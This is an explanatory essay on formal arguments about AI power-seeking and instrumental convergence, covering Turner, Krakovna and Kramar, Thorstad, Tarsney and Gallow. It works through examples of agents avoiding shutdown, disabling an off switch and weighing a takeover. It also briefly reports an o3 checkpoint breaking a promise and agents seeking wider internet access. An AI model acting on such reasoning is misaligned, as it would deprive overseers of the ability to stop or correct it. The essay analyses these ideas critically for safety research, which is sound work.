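The result doesn't follow from the definition of power alone. States with more power are by definition better on average, but a state can be better on average without being the right destination for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

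These figures come from a small world in which a traveller can walk to an inn or to a crossroads. At the inn, it can stay for good or go on to the crossroads, and from there it can settle at a lake or in a village. A patient traveller has power 3/4 at the inn, where it can still choose among three final places, and 2/3 at the crossroads, where only two remain. But it should go to the inn only if the inn is the best of the three, which is true a third of the time. Otherwise the inn just delays its arrival at the lake or the village.

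The theorem covers forks where each choice rules out the options the other leads to. It does not apply here because both moves lead to the crossroads. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common in worlds with irreversible actions, and they model shutdown as irreversible.

### Dropping the optimal agent

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the argument does not require optimality. They simplify Pac-Man to three outcomes: dying to the ghost, eating an apple and eating a cherry. The table shows every way of assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and what a utility maximiser would choose in each case.

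| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |

Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the apple turns each row that leads to the ghost into one that leads to the apple, and swapping those of the ghost and the cherry turns it into one that leads to the cherry. So twice as many rows lead to survival as to death.

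An agent that always chose the worst outcome would also meet the ghost in only two rows out of six. An agent that picked at random among outcomes worth at least 5 would always survive in two rows and have an even chance of surviving in the other four, so death would not be the likelier result in any row. Neither agent maximises utility, but as with the maximiser, changing the utilities changes what they choose.

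Turner and Tadepalli call this property retargetability. Let θ be the parameters of a decision process, such as a utility function, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the process produces an outcome in the set A. The process is retargetable from A to B if some fixed rearrangement of the parameters turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n different rearrangements do this, always produce allowed settings, and never produce the same setting twice, then every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. In the table, A is the ghost, B is the two fruits, and n is 2.

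The parameters don't have to be utilities. For example, a machine might have a dial with six positions and send Pac-Man into the ghost only when the dial is at position 1. Swapping position 1 with any other position saves him, so the machine is retargetable from death to survival.

By contrast, a process that sends Pac-Man into the ghost whatever its parameters are is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it. A process that picks one of the three outcomes at random also ignores its parameters, but it meets the definition trivially because it already favours survival by two to one. Picking a random outcome is very different from making random moves, which usually kills Pac-Man early. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

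Retargetability produces a tendency only if there are more outcomes of one kind than of the other. With one ghost and one apple, every setting that favours the ghost would have a partner that favours the apple, so the two counts would be equal.

### Leaving the first room

The three-outcome game shows how the count works, but nobody trains agents by giving them a table of utilities. Turner and Tadepalli therefore apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game was hard for AI for a long time because its rewards are rare.

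In the example, the player's first action can be up, down, left, right or jump, and the player dies unless it goes down. If one assigns rewards directly to the five actions, a process that picks the best-rewarded action will choose something other than down for four fifths of each orbit in which the rewards differ, so it tends to die. If one assigns rewards to what eventually happens, most reward functions favour going down, because the player can reach very little once it is dead. The same kind of counting therefore gives opposite results depending on whether the rewards apply to actions or to outcomes.

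Turner and Tadepalli then consider an agent that maximises the reward of the screen it sees at step 1,000. A player that leaves the first room can reach far more screens. If staying allowed a thousand different screens and leaving allowed a million more, at least a thousand times as many reward functions in each orbit would favour leaving as staying.

Realistic training algorithms are not perfect maximisers, so Turner and Tadepalli next suppose that a reinforcement learning algorithm receives a fixed reward for each kind of item the player is holding at the end. DQN, an early Atari-playing algorithm from DeepMind, explores too poorly to leave the first room. No choice of item values can change that, so DQN is not retargetable to outcomes outside the room. A better algorithm might also explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword. If it trains an agent that stays in the first room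 with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values makes it train an agent that goes for the sword instead. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much more thoroughly, should be retargetable to even more outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better training algorithms tend to be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce power-seeking agents. They support this with an argument about the game and some proofs, rather than with training experiments. Their argument would explain why weak agents might show no sign of a tendency that stronger ones would have. An agent that cannot learn how to prevent its own shutdown will not do so, whatever its reward function.

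Retargetability is also much of what makes AI useful. A company that sells an AI agent wants it to book flights for one customer and fix software for another. But Turner and Tadepalli point out that their results do not show anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. An AI may share its developers' aims, or its decisions may not be retargetable in the relevant way.

### Goals that training leaves open

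Developers choose a reward function and train on it, rather than picking one from an orbit at random. The result depends on that training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the theorems to this case.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function. Many reward functions would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal, and they call the set of all such functions the training-compatible goal set. In the platform game where the coin was always at the right-hand end, this set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

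The goals in the set can also assign any reward to states that never came up in training. Swapping the rewards of two such states therefore gives another goal that fits the training just as well.

Suppose the agent is now in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The shutdown state pays its reward once. If the agent carries on, it can reach a recurring state, one that it can return to again and again. For example, a robot might pass a charging dock on its next step and on every third step after that. At a discount of 0.9, the visits count for

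1 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁶ + … = 1/(1 − 0.729), or about 3.7 visits.

Suppose shutdown is worth 10 and each visit to the dock is worth 2. The visits are then worth about 7.4 in total, so the robot shuts down if the dock is all it can gain by carrying on. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 2 and the visits about 37, so the robot carries on. The swap always changes the robot's choice from shutdown to carrying on if the visits together count for more than one visit. In that case, the robot chooses shutdown only if its reward is higher than the dock's, and the swap gives that higher reward to the dock, where the robot receives it repeatedly.

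With n recurring states of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown is matched with n goals that do not. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For nine such states, this is at least 90%.

The result needs six assumptions, all of which they list:

- The agent learns a goal in training.
- Which compatible goal it learns is random, with each equally likely.
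- The world has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent cares enough about the future.
- Nothing the agent saw in training is reachable from the new situation.

Patience matters because a distant state counts for less. If the robot first reached the dock on its twentieth step, its visits there would together count for only about half a visit at a discount factor of 0.9, and the swap might not change its choice. At 0.99, they would count for about 28 visits.

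The ban on negative rewards also matters. If every state had a reward of −1, an agent that shut down would receive −1 once, while an agent that carried on would receive it at every step. Swapping equal rewards changes nothing, so shutdown would be optimal for every goal in the orbit.

The hardest assumption to accept is that every compatible goal is equally likely. A goal that rewards coins in the training levels and one particular patch of wall in all new levels fits the training perfectly, but a network is very unlikely to learn it. In the coin experiment, what the agents had learned carried over to new levels. Krakovna and Kramar themselves describe a goal as a set of favoured features of the world, and treat it as a separate number for each state only for simplicity. If an agent values every state with a coin in it, nobody can swap the reward of one new state without changing the feature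 the agent responds to.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, makes a related criticism of Krakovna and Kramar's proof. The proof no longer requires the agent to be optimal for the reward its developers chose, but it still idealises the agent by assuming that it has learned some goal compatible with training.

### Counting sheep in Dreamland

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the counting itself. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he suggests replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state corresponds to something harmless inside the machine, such as counting sheep.

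The earlier world has one "off" state and nine other places to stay. If all the rewards differ, a patient agent prefers "off" in 10% of the orbit. If 91 dream states replace the "off" state, the agent prefers to enter Dreamland in 91% of the orbit. Nothing important has changed, because the agent is still out of action.

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, developers can easily fix the shutdown problem just by teaching their agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much the same, they can no longer argue by counting states, as the original argument that most agents would avoid shutdown did.

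The best reply is to accept the second option but count outcomes differently. An agent that collects coins gets nothing from any dream state, so all dream states are worth the same to it. Rearranging the rewards so that one dream state is worth 10 and its neighbour 0 produces a goal that hardly anyone would give an agent and that training would be unlikely to produce. If two states count as different outcomes only when likely goals would reward them differently, Dreamland is roughly one outcome, however many states it has. The ways of using a working robot still count as many outcomes, because people want different things from robots.

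This reply preserves the conclusion for many goals, but the argument now depends on an assumption about which goals are likely. It also raises doubts about treating shutdown as a single state, because the world carries on after an agent is switched off. An agent that wants a forest to survive would distinguish between many futures in which it is off. If it is shut down, it loses its influence over which of them happens. That may be a serious loss if the agent is the forest's only protector, but a small one if capable people are looking after the forest.

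### Swapped values and real training

Thorstad's other objection applies even if everyone agrees on the list of states. An agent acts on the values it has, so rearranging them does not tell us what it will do. Presumably the theorems are meant to show that an agent is willing to shut down only by luck, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the many rearrangements that would make it resist.

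Thorstad doubts that the rearrangements are close alternatives to an agent's actual utilities. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Someone with these values swapped would like robbery and hate helping, but a slightly different childhood would not have made Thorstad that person. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

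Trained agents do sometimes learn the wrong goal, as the agents that hoarded useless keys did, but keys had accompanied reward throughout training. The mistakes that training produces seem to come from such associations, so a list of them would look quite different from an orbit. Some of these mistakes, such as seeking a grader's approval, may still favour staying on in some situations.

One can also defend the shutdown result without random swapping. Almost every task that people assign, from delivering parcels to proving theorems, requires a working agent. A count over realistic tasks would therefore favour staying on, at least for an agent that cared only about its task. This seems a better argument than the count over orbits. But "deliver the parcels unless someone tells you to stop" is also a realistic goal, and developers have good reasons to train for it. Turner and colleagues recognise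 that designers try to choose good reward functions, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

Turner has become more critical of how he first presented the work. He made the 2022 argument that reward need not become a network's goal, and in a footnote to their paper, he and Tadepalli warn that they are speaking loosely when they treat reward functions as goals. He later added a stronger warning to his introduction to the waiting game, calling this way of thinking a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of AI.

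An early critic had told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The critic accepted that a highly intelligent planner with a random goal would probably seek power, but argued that a randomly initialised network trained on a random reward would probably get stuck early and never form anything like a goal. Turner disagreed at the time, but later wrote that the critic had been right and that not listening had been a serious error. He still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan using an internal utility function.

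### What each theorem needs

The three sets of results depend on the ideal agent to different degrees.

| Result | What the decision-maker must be like | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | It follows an optimal policy in a finite world that it fully observes | Which reward functions are likely |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Changing its parameters redirects it towards a larger set of outcomes | Which parameter settings are likely |
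| Krakovna and Kramar | It has learned a goal and acts optimally for that goal in a new situation | Whether all compatible goals are equally likely, as the proof assumes |

Krakovna and Kramar's result is the most directly about training, but it assumes more of the ideal agent's properties than Turner and Tadepalli's does. The agent must keep a fixed goal in an unfamiliar situation and plan perfectly to achieve it. A network that only maps familiar situations to actions does not do this, though a trained planner might come close in a narrow range of situations.

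Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not require search, consistent preferences or unlimited computation, so it can apply directly to a learned system if researchers can specify the parameters and show that changing them redirects the outcome. Language models clearly have this property to some extent, since a new belief about the grader was enough to redirect the late o3 checkpoint. A user can redirect an agent even more easily by giving it a different task.

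The theorem bears on shutdown only if such changes also affect how the agent responds to the off switch. A model could be highly retargetable across tasks and still comply with every shutdown instruction. In that choice it would resemble the process that always sends Pac-Man into the ghost, and the theorem would give no reason to expect resistance. Researchers can test this by giving an agent many realistic tasks, interrupting each one with an instruction to stop, and checking whether its response depends on how much of the task is left or how important the task seems. If it does, the count over likely tasks becomes a forecast of what the agent will do.

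## Whether instrumental convergence needs a maximiser

Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that AI would resist shutdown, and they did not count reward functions to reach that prediction. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarises the argument using his chess robot, which plays no chess while it is off and so should try to stay on. He says that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, while very smart people kept arguing against it.

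Bostrom used the name "instrumental convergence thesis" for the idea that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because these would help with a wide range of goals. He lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

Thorstad points out that this combines two claims, and that an argument for catastrophe needs a third.

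- **Realisation:** some means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- **Catastrophe:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

### What each claim takes from the ideal agent

The realisation claim is about goals and the world, so it hardly depends on the agent being an ideal maximiser. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" and applies it to any policy with a simple goal. The remark is equally true of a perfect planner and an agent that acts from habit. There are exceptions, such as the AI Gallow imagines in *Instrumental Divergence*, which only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to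 gather resources would just delay the milk.

Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the claim also needs a definition of "promoting" a goal. Whether a spare generator promotes a robot's goal of finishing its work, for example, depends on what the generator is compared with. It makes the robot more likely to finish than having no electricity would, but perhaps no more likely than mains power would.

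The claim that an agent will pursue a means requires more than the claim that the means is useful. The agent's goal has to last long enough for the means to help, and the agent has to notice the means and choose it because of its consequences. Even then, the agent may not pursue a useful means. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An ideal agent would also weigh the time and the chance of failure, so maximisation guarantees only that it pursues a means whenever doing so is its best option.

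Omohundro's *Basic AI Drives* (2008) predicted that self-improving systems would become rational economic agents and then protect their utility functions. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. But a very poor system might accept payment to change its utility function to promote a marketer's products. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals to win the trust of potential partners, or drop a part of its utility function that takes too many resources to store.

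Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it. This seems right about an agent whose goal lapses. But a maximiser deciding today whether to allow a change tomorrow judges the result by today's utility function, which usually gives it a reason to refuse. The case for goal preservation therefore depends heavily on how the ideal agent chooses.

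The catastrophe claim depends even more on the agent being a maximiser. Bostrom considers an expected utility maximiser that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check increases its confidence by less than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the agent has no better option, it never has a reason to stop.

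*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves results about a utility-maximising agent in a universe divided into regions. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and picks the feasible strategy with the highest total. Suppose it wants telescopes in one region and is indifferent to another, where people live. Covering the inhabited region with solar panels uses 5 units of energy and later returns 20, leaving 15 more for telescopes. Extra resources never reduce the agent's options, so if it can use the energy, it builds the panels unless its utility function gives it a reason not to. It trades with the inhabitants only if it gains more by trading than by using force.

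The ideal utility-maximising agent has a fixed utility function, knows exactly how the world will respond, and compares every possible strategy without using any time or computation. The instrumental convergence result shows what such an agent would do, but it is little evidence of what an agent without these features would do.

### Tarsney's random maximiser

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much of the pursuit claim holds if we assume that the agent is an expected utility maximiser but know nothing about its goal. He doubts the argument that highly optimised agents must become maximisers, but adopts the assumption because it is standard.

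Tarsney's agent has a randomly drawn utility function over a finite list of at least three outcomes. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any range of utility functions, and the agent must not value all outcomes equally. Tarsney leaves everything else open. The agent chooses at random between equally good options.

According to Tarsney, a position gives an agent more power if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of gambles over outcomes. He defines "wider" precisely in four ways.

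| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every gamble the other position offers, and more | More likely to take the powerful position |
| Interiority | Every gamble the other offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Almost certain to take it |
| Permuted inclusion | A copy of the other's gambles with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least as likely to take it as not |
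| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, with room to adjust each gamble in any direction | More likely to take it |

As an example of inclusion, suppose one café offers only tea and another offers tea and coffee. An agent that prefers coffee goes to the second café. An agent that prefers tea is indifferent between the two cafés and tosses a coin. If the two preferences are equally likely, the agent goes to the second café 75% of the time.

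Survival fits this pattern, with some idealisation. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so it has only one gamble over the future. A surviving agent could also do nothing, which Tarsney supposes would give it the same gamble, and it usually has other options too. Survival therefore gives it at least as much power. Free information works similarly, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

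Few real choices are like this, since most options rule out something that another option allows. The relabelled versions cover more cases, but permuted inclusion gives a weaker result. Tarsney shows why with the example of an agent that can go up or down.

| Choice | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first gamble | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second gamble | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

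Going up offers one gamble, and going down offers the same gamble with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus a second gamble. One might expect the second gamble to make going down a more common choice.

Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities of outcomes 1 and 2. The expected utility of going up exceeds that of the first gamble available by going down by (u₁ − u₂)/6, and that of the second by (u₁ − u₂)/3. An agent that prefers outcome 1 therefore does best by going up, while one that prefers outcome 2 would rather take either gamble. The extra gamble is best only for agents that would have gone down anyway, so a random agent is equally likely to go either way. The theorem about separate parts of a Markov decision process does not cover this case, because both directions lead to the same three outcomes.

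### Why no ranking covers every choice

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each.

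An easy-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the others 1. It gets an expected utility of 1 by eliminating the bad outcome and 5/6 by raising the chance of a good one. A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. It gets 1/3 by eliminating an outcome it doesn't value and 1/2 by raising the chance of its favourite. If nearly all the agents we might meet are easy to please, most will choose to eliminate an outcome, and if nearly all are hard to please, most will choose to raise the chance of one. Without knowing anything about their goals, we cannot say which position is more powerful in a sense that predicts their choice.

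The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because nothing is better than that for either agent. Absolute power is probably unattainable, but Tarsney shows that coming close to it is nearly as attractive. His results are therefore more informative about an AI that could dominate the world than about one among many competitors.

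The risk of failure still matters. Suppose an attempt to gain absolute power succeeds with probability p, and that success is worth 1 and failure 0. The hard-to-please agent can already get 1/2, so it makes the attempt if p is above 1/2, while the easy-to-please agent never takes the risk because it can already get 1.

Gaining power in this sense need not leave anyone else with less, either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so meek that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the choice of topping. One agent's gain in power is more likely to reduce another's when they want different things and will not give way.

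### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also assumes a rational agent with random desires, whom he calls Sia, but finds less support for Bostrom's list. In any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one act keeps her alive and the other destroys her. With more than two acts, the probabilities can differ, but she still chooses each of n acts with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts.

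He does find three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose a certain outcome or either of two gambles, each an even chance between two further outcomes, and the values of all five outcomes come independently from the same bell curve. Each gamble's expected utility is the average of two values, so it tends to be less extreme than the value of the certain outcome. Sia picks the certain outcome about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32% of the time. This hardly supports Bostrom's list, since becoming more intelligent or inventing new technology may make the future less predictable.

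Sia's second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can choose between a and b if she keeps them, but will choose a if she changes them. She is then comparing the better of two outcomes with a third, so if all three values come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.

The third is towards choices that lead to more choices, as in Turner's waiting game. If Sia can take a prize today or wait and choose from four equally promising ones later, she waits 80% of the time.

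Having more choices later often requires survival, but not always. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With at most five rounds, she has six plans: take the safe option in one of the five rounds, or never take it. If she is equally likely to adopt any of the six and sticks to her plan, she has a 5/6 chance of starting with roulette.

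Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to say either. Tarsney, however, thinks even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

### Does it matter how an outcome came about?

Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival largely because they describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's framework, different choices can lead to the same outcome, so an agent that stays on and does nothing can get whatever it would have got by shutting down. Gallow mainly considers decisions in which each outcome includes the choice that led to it. Staying on and doing nothing is then a different outcome from shutting down, and Gallow's agent, Sia, may prefer either.

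The gap narrows if staying on leads to further choices, because being off is then rarely the best outcome Sia could reach. Gallow would attribute this to the bias he describes towards options that leave more choices later, since Sia doesn't prefer survival for its own sake.

Gallow and Tarsney also make different assumptions about random goals. Gallow assumes that each world is as likely to be better than average by a given amount as it is to be worse by that amount, and that how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes another. Tarsney assumes neither, so his results have to cover both easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents.

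Each framework captures something about real goals. An agent that wants a forest to survive will value nearly all futures that contain the forest, whether or not it is running in them. This pattern is very unlikely under Gallow's assumption that values are independent. But developers can try to train an AI to care about how an outcome came about. Such an AI might rather obey an instruction and be off than ignore it and sit idle, and Tarsney's argument for survival would not apply to it.

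### An agent with several goals and scruples

Neither result covers agents that are not simple maximisers. Thorstad offers himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

The realisation claim and a mild version of the pursuit claim hold for him. The catastrophe claim fails whether or not he maximises utility, because an expected utility maximiser can also have scruples if its utility function gives them enough weight.

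An AI with scruples about taking power from humanity may still do so if the gain is large enough. Suppose it counts taking power as a loss of 1,000 and each new laboratory as a gain of 10. It would turn down a takeover that brought it 50 laboratories but accept one that brought it 200. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment rapid swamping. If the AI counted the loss of human power as only 100, he would call it catastrophic underweighting. An AI with an absolute ban on taking power would refuse for any number of laboratories, but it would violate the continuity axiom and so would not be an expected utility maximiser.

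Thorstad thinks training is unlikely to produce such extreme errors in capable systems. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that it understands the moral objection, but the late o3 checkpoint also understood its promise and usually broke it. The catastrophe claim therefore depends on how much weight the objection has when the model acts.

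### An agent satisfied with enough

Some agents accept any plan that is good enough, which economists call satisficing. Suppose an AI has to make 32 paperclips and accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. An ordinary plan has a 99.5% chance, so the AI makes the paperclips, checks them once and stops. Unlike Bostrom's maximiser, it has no reason to keep checking.

The realisation claim still holds, because wire and electricity help the AI make paperclips. The pursuit claim partly holds. If someone is about to cut the power after ten paperclips, the AI would fall short of its goal, so it has a reason to keep the power on, but only until it has finished.

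The main argument for catastrophe does not apply to an AI that accepts any plan meeting a set target, because exceeding the target does not make a plan more acceptable. But the AI could still choose an extravagant plan. Seizing a wire factory might give a 99% chance of success, and the AI could settle on that plan if it considered it first. A very demanding target would bring back much of the maximiser's behaviour, because it might be achievable only with enormous resources.

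### An agent that plans only within its task

A chess program searches through moves on a board, and Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that the program's goal has no meaning outside that search. More computing power would let the program look further ahead in the game, but it would never find a plan to protect its power cable, because no sequence of chess moves contains one.

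This is a good reply to anyone who expects an ordinary chess program to defend itself. Staying switched on helps the program win, so the realisation claim is true of it, but the pursuit claim fails because the program cannot consider staying on as a means of winning. Omohundro's robot is different because it plans in the physical world.

A language-model agent may be somewhere in between. Its planning may end with its task, but it can often run commands on a computer, and nobody has listed everything those commands could do. If it has four hours to repair a program, it has a reason to keep its process running for those four hours, but no reason to prevent its developers from retraining it next week. It may also gather resources that are useful for almost any task. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, said the agents worked hard to get better internet access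 because it might help them generally.

For such an agent, the pursuit claim holds only within the task. The catastrophe claim would hold only if the task were very large or never ended, or if the agent took a disastrous shortcut in a short one.

An agent might seek power without planning to. If gaining access or keeping options open often led to reward in training, a policy gradient could strengthen these habits directly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalising power-seeking whenever trainers notice it might teach a system to do it more discreetly. This argument for the pursuit claim doesn't require a maximiser, but it predicts only the kinds of power-seeking that training rewarded, or kinds similar enough for the habit to carry over.

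### A reason to avoid interruption

The strongest part of the argument does not assume that the agent's goals are random. In reply to Gallow, *The Veto Variable* points out that if a task takes time, stopping the agent before it finishes makes success less likely. A competent planner that wants to finish such a task and can foresee an interruption therefore has some reason to avoid being interrupted, whether the task is to cure a disease or count grains of sand.

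In the paper's own words, this gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 to an agent and being stopped is worth 0, and there is a 2% chance that someone will stop it. Disabling the off switch would remove this risk, but there is a 5% chance that someone would notice and cancel the task. Leaving the switch alone is worth 98 and disabling it is worth 95, so a maximiser leaves it alone. If the chance of being stopped rises to 20%, leaving the switch alone is worth 80, so the maximiser disables it.

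A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 90 would also disable the switch in the second case. In the first case, both options meet that threshold, so it might disable the switch even though a maximiser would not. Satisficing makes an agent seek fewer resources, but does not always make the agent easier to turn off.

An agent has less reason to resist being stopped if it thinks people may be right to stop it. If they usually intervene only when it is about to ruin the task, being stopped does little to set back its goal, and it may even prefer to keep the off switch working. *The Veto Variable* therefore limits its argument to agents that treat their goal, and their own competence at pursuing it, as settled.

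The paper also assumes complete preferences, so its argument does not apply to an agent with the preferential gaps that Thornley proposes.
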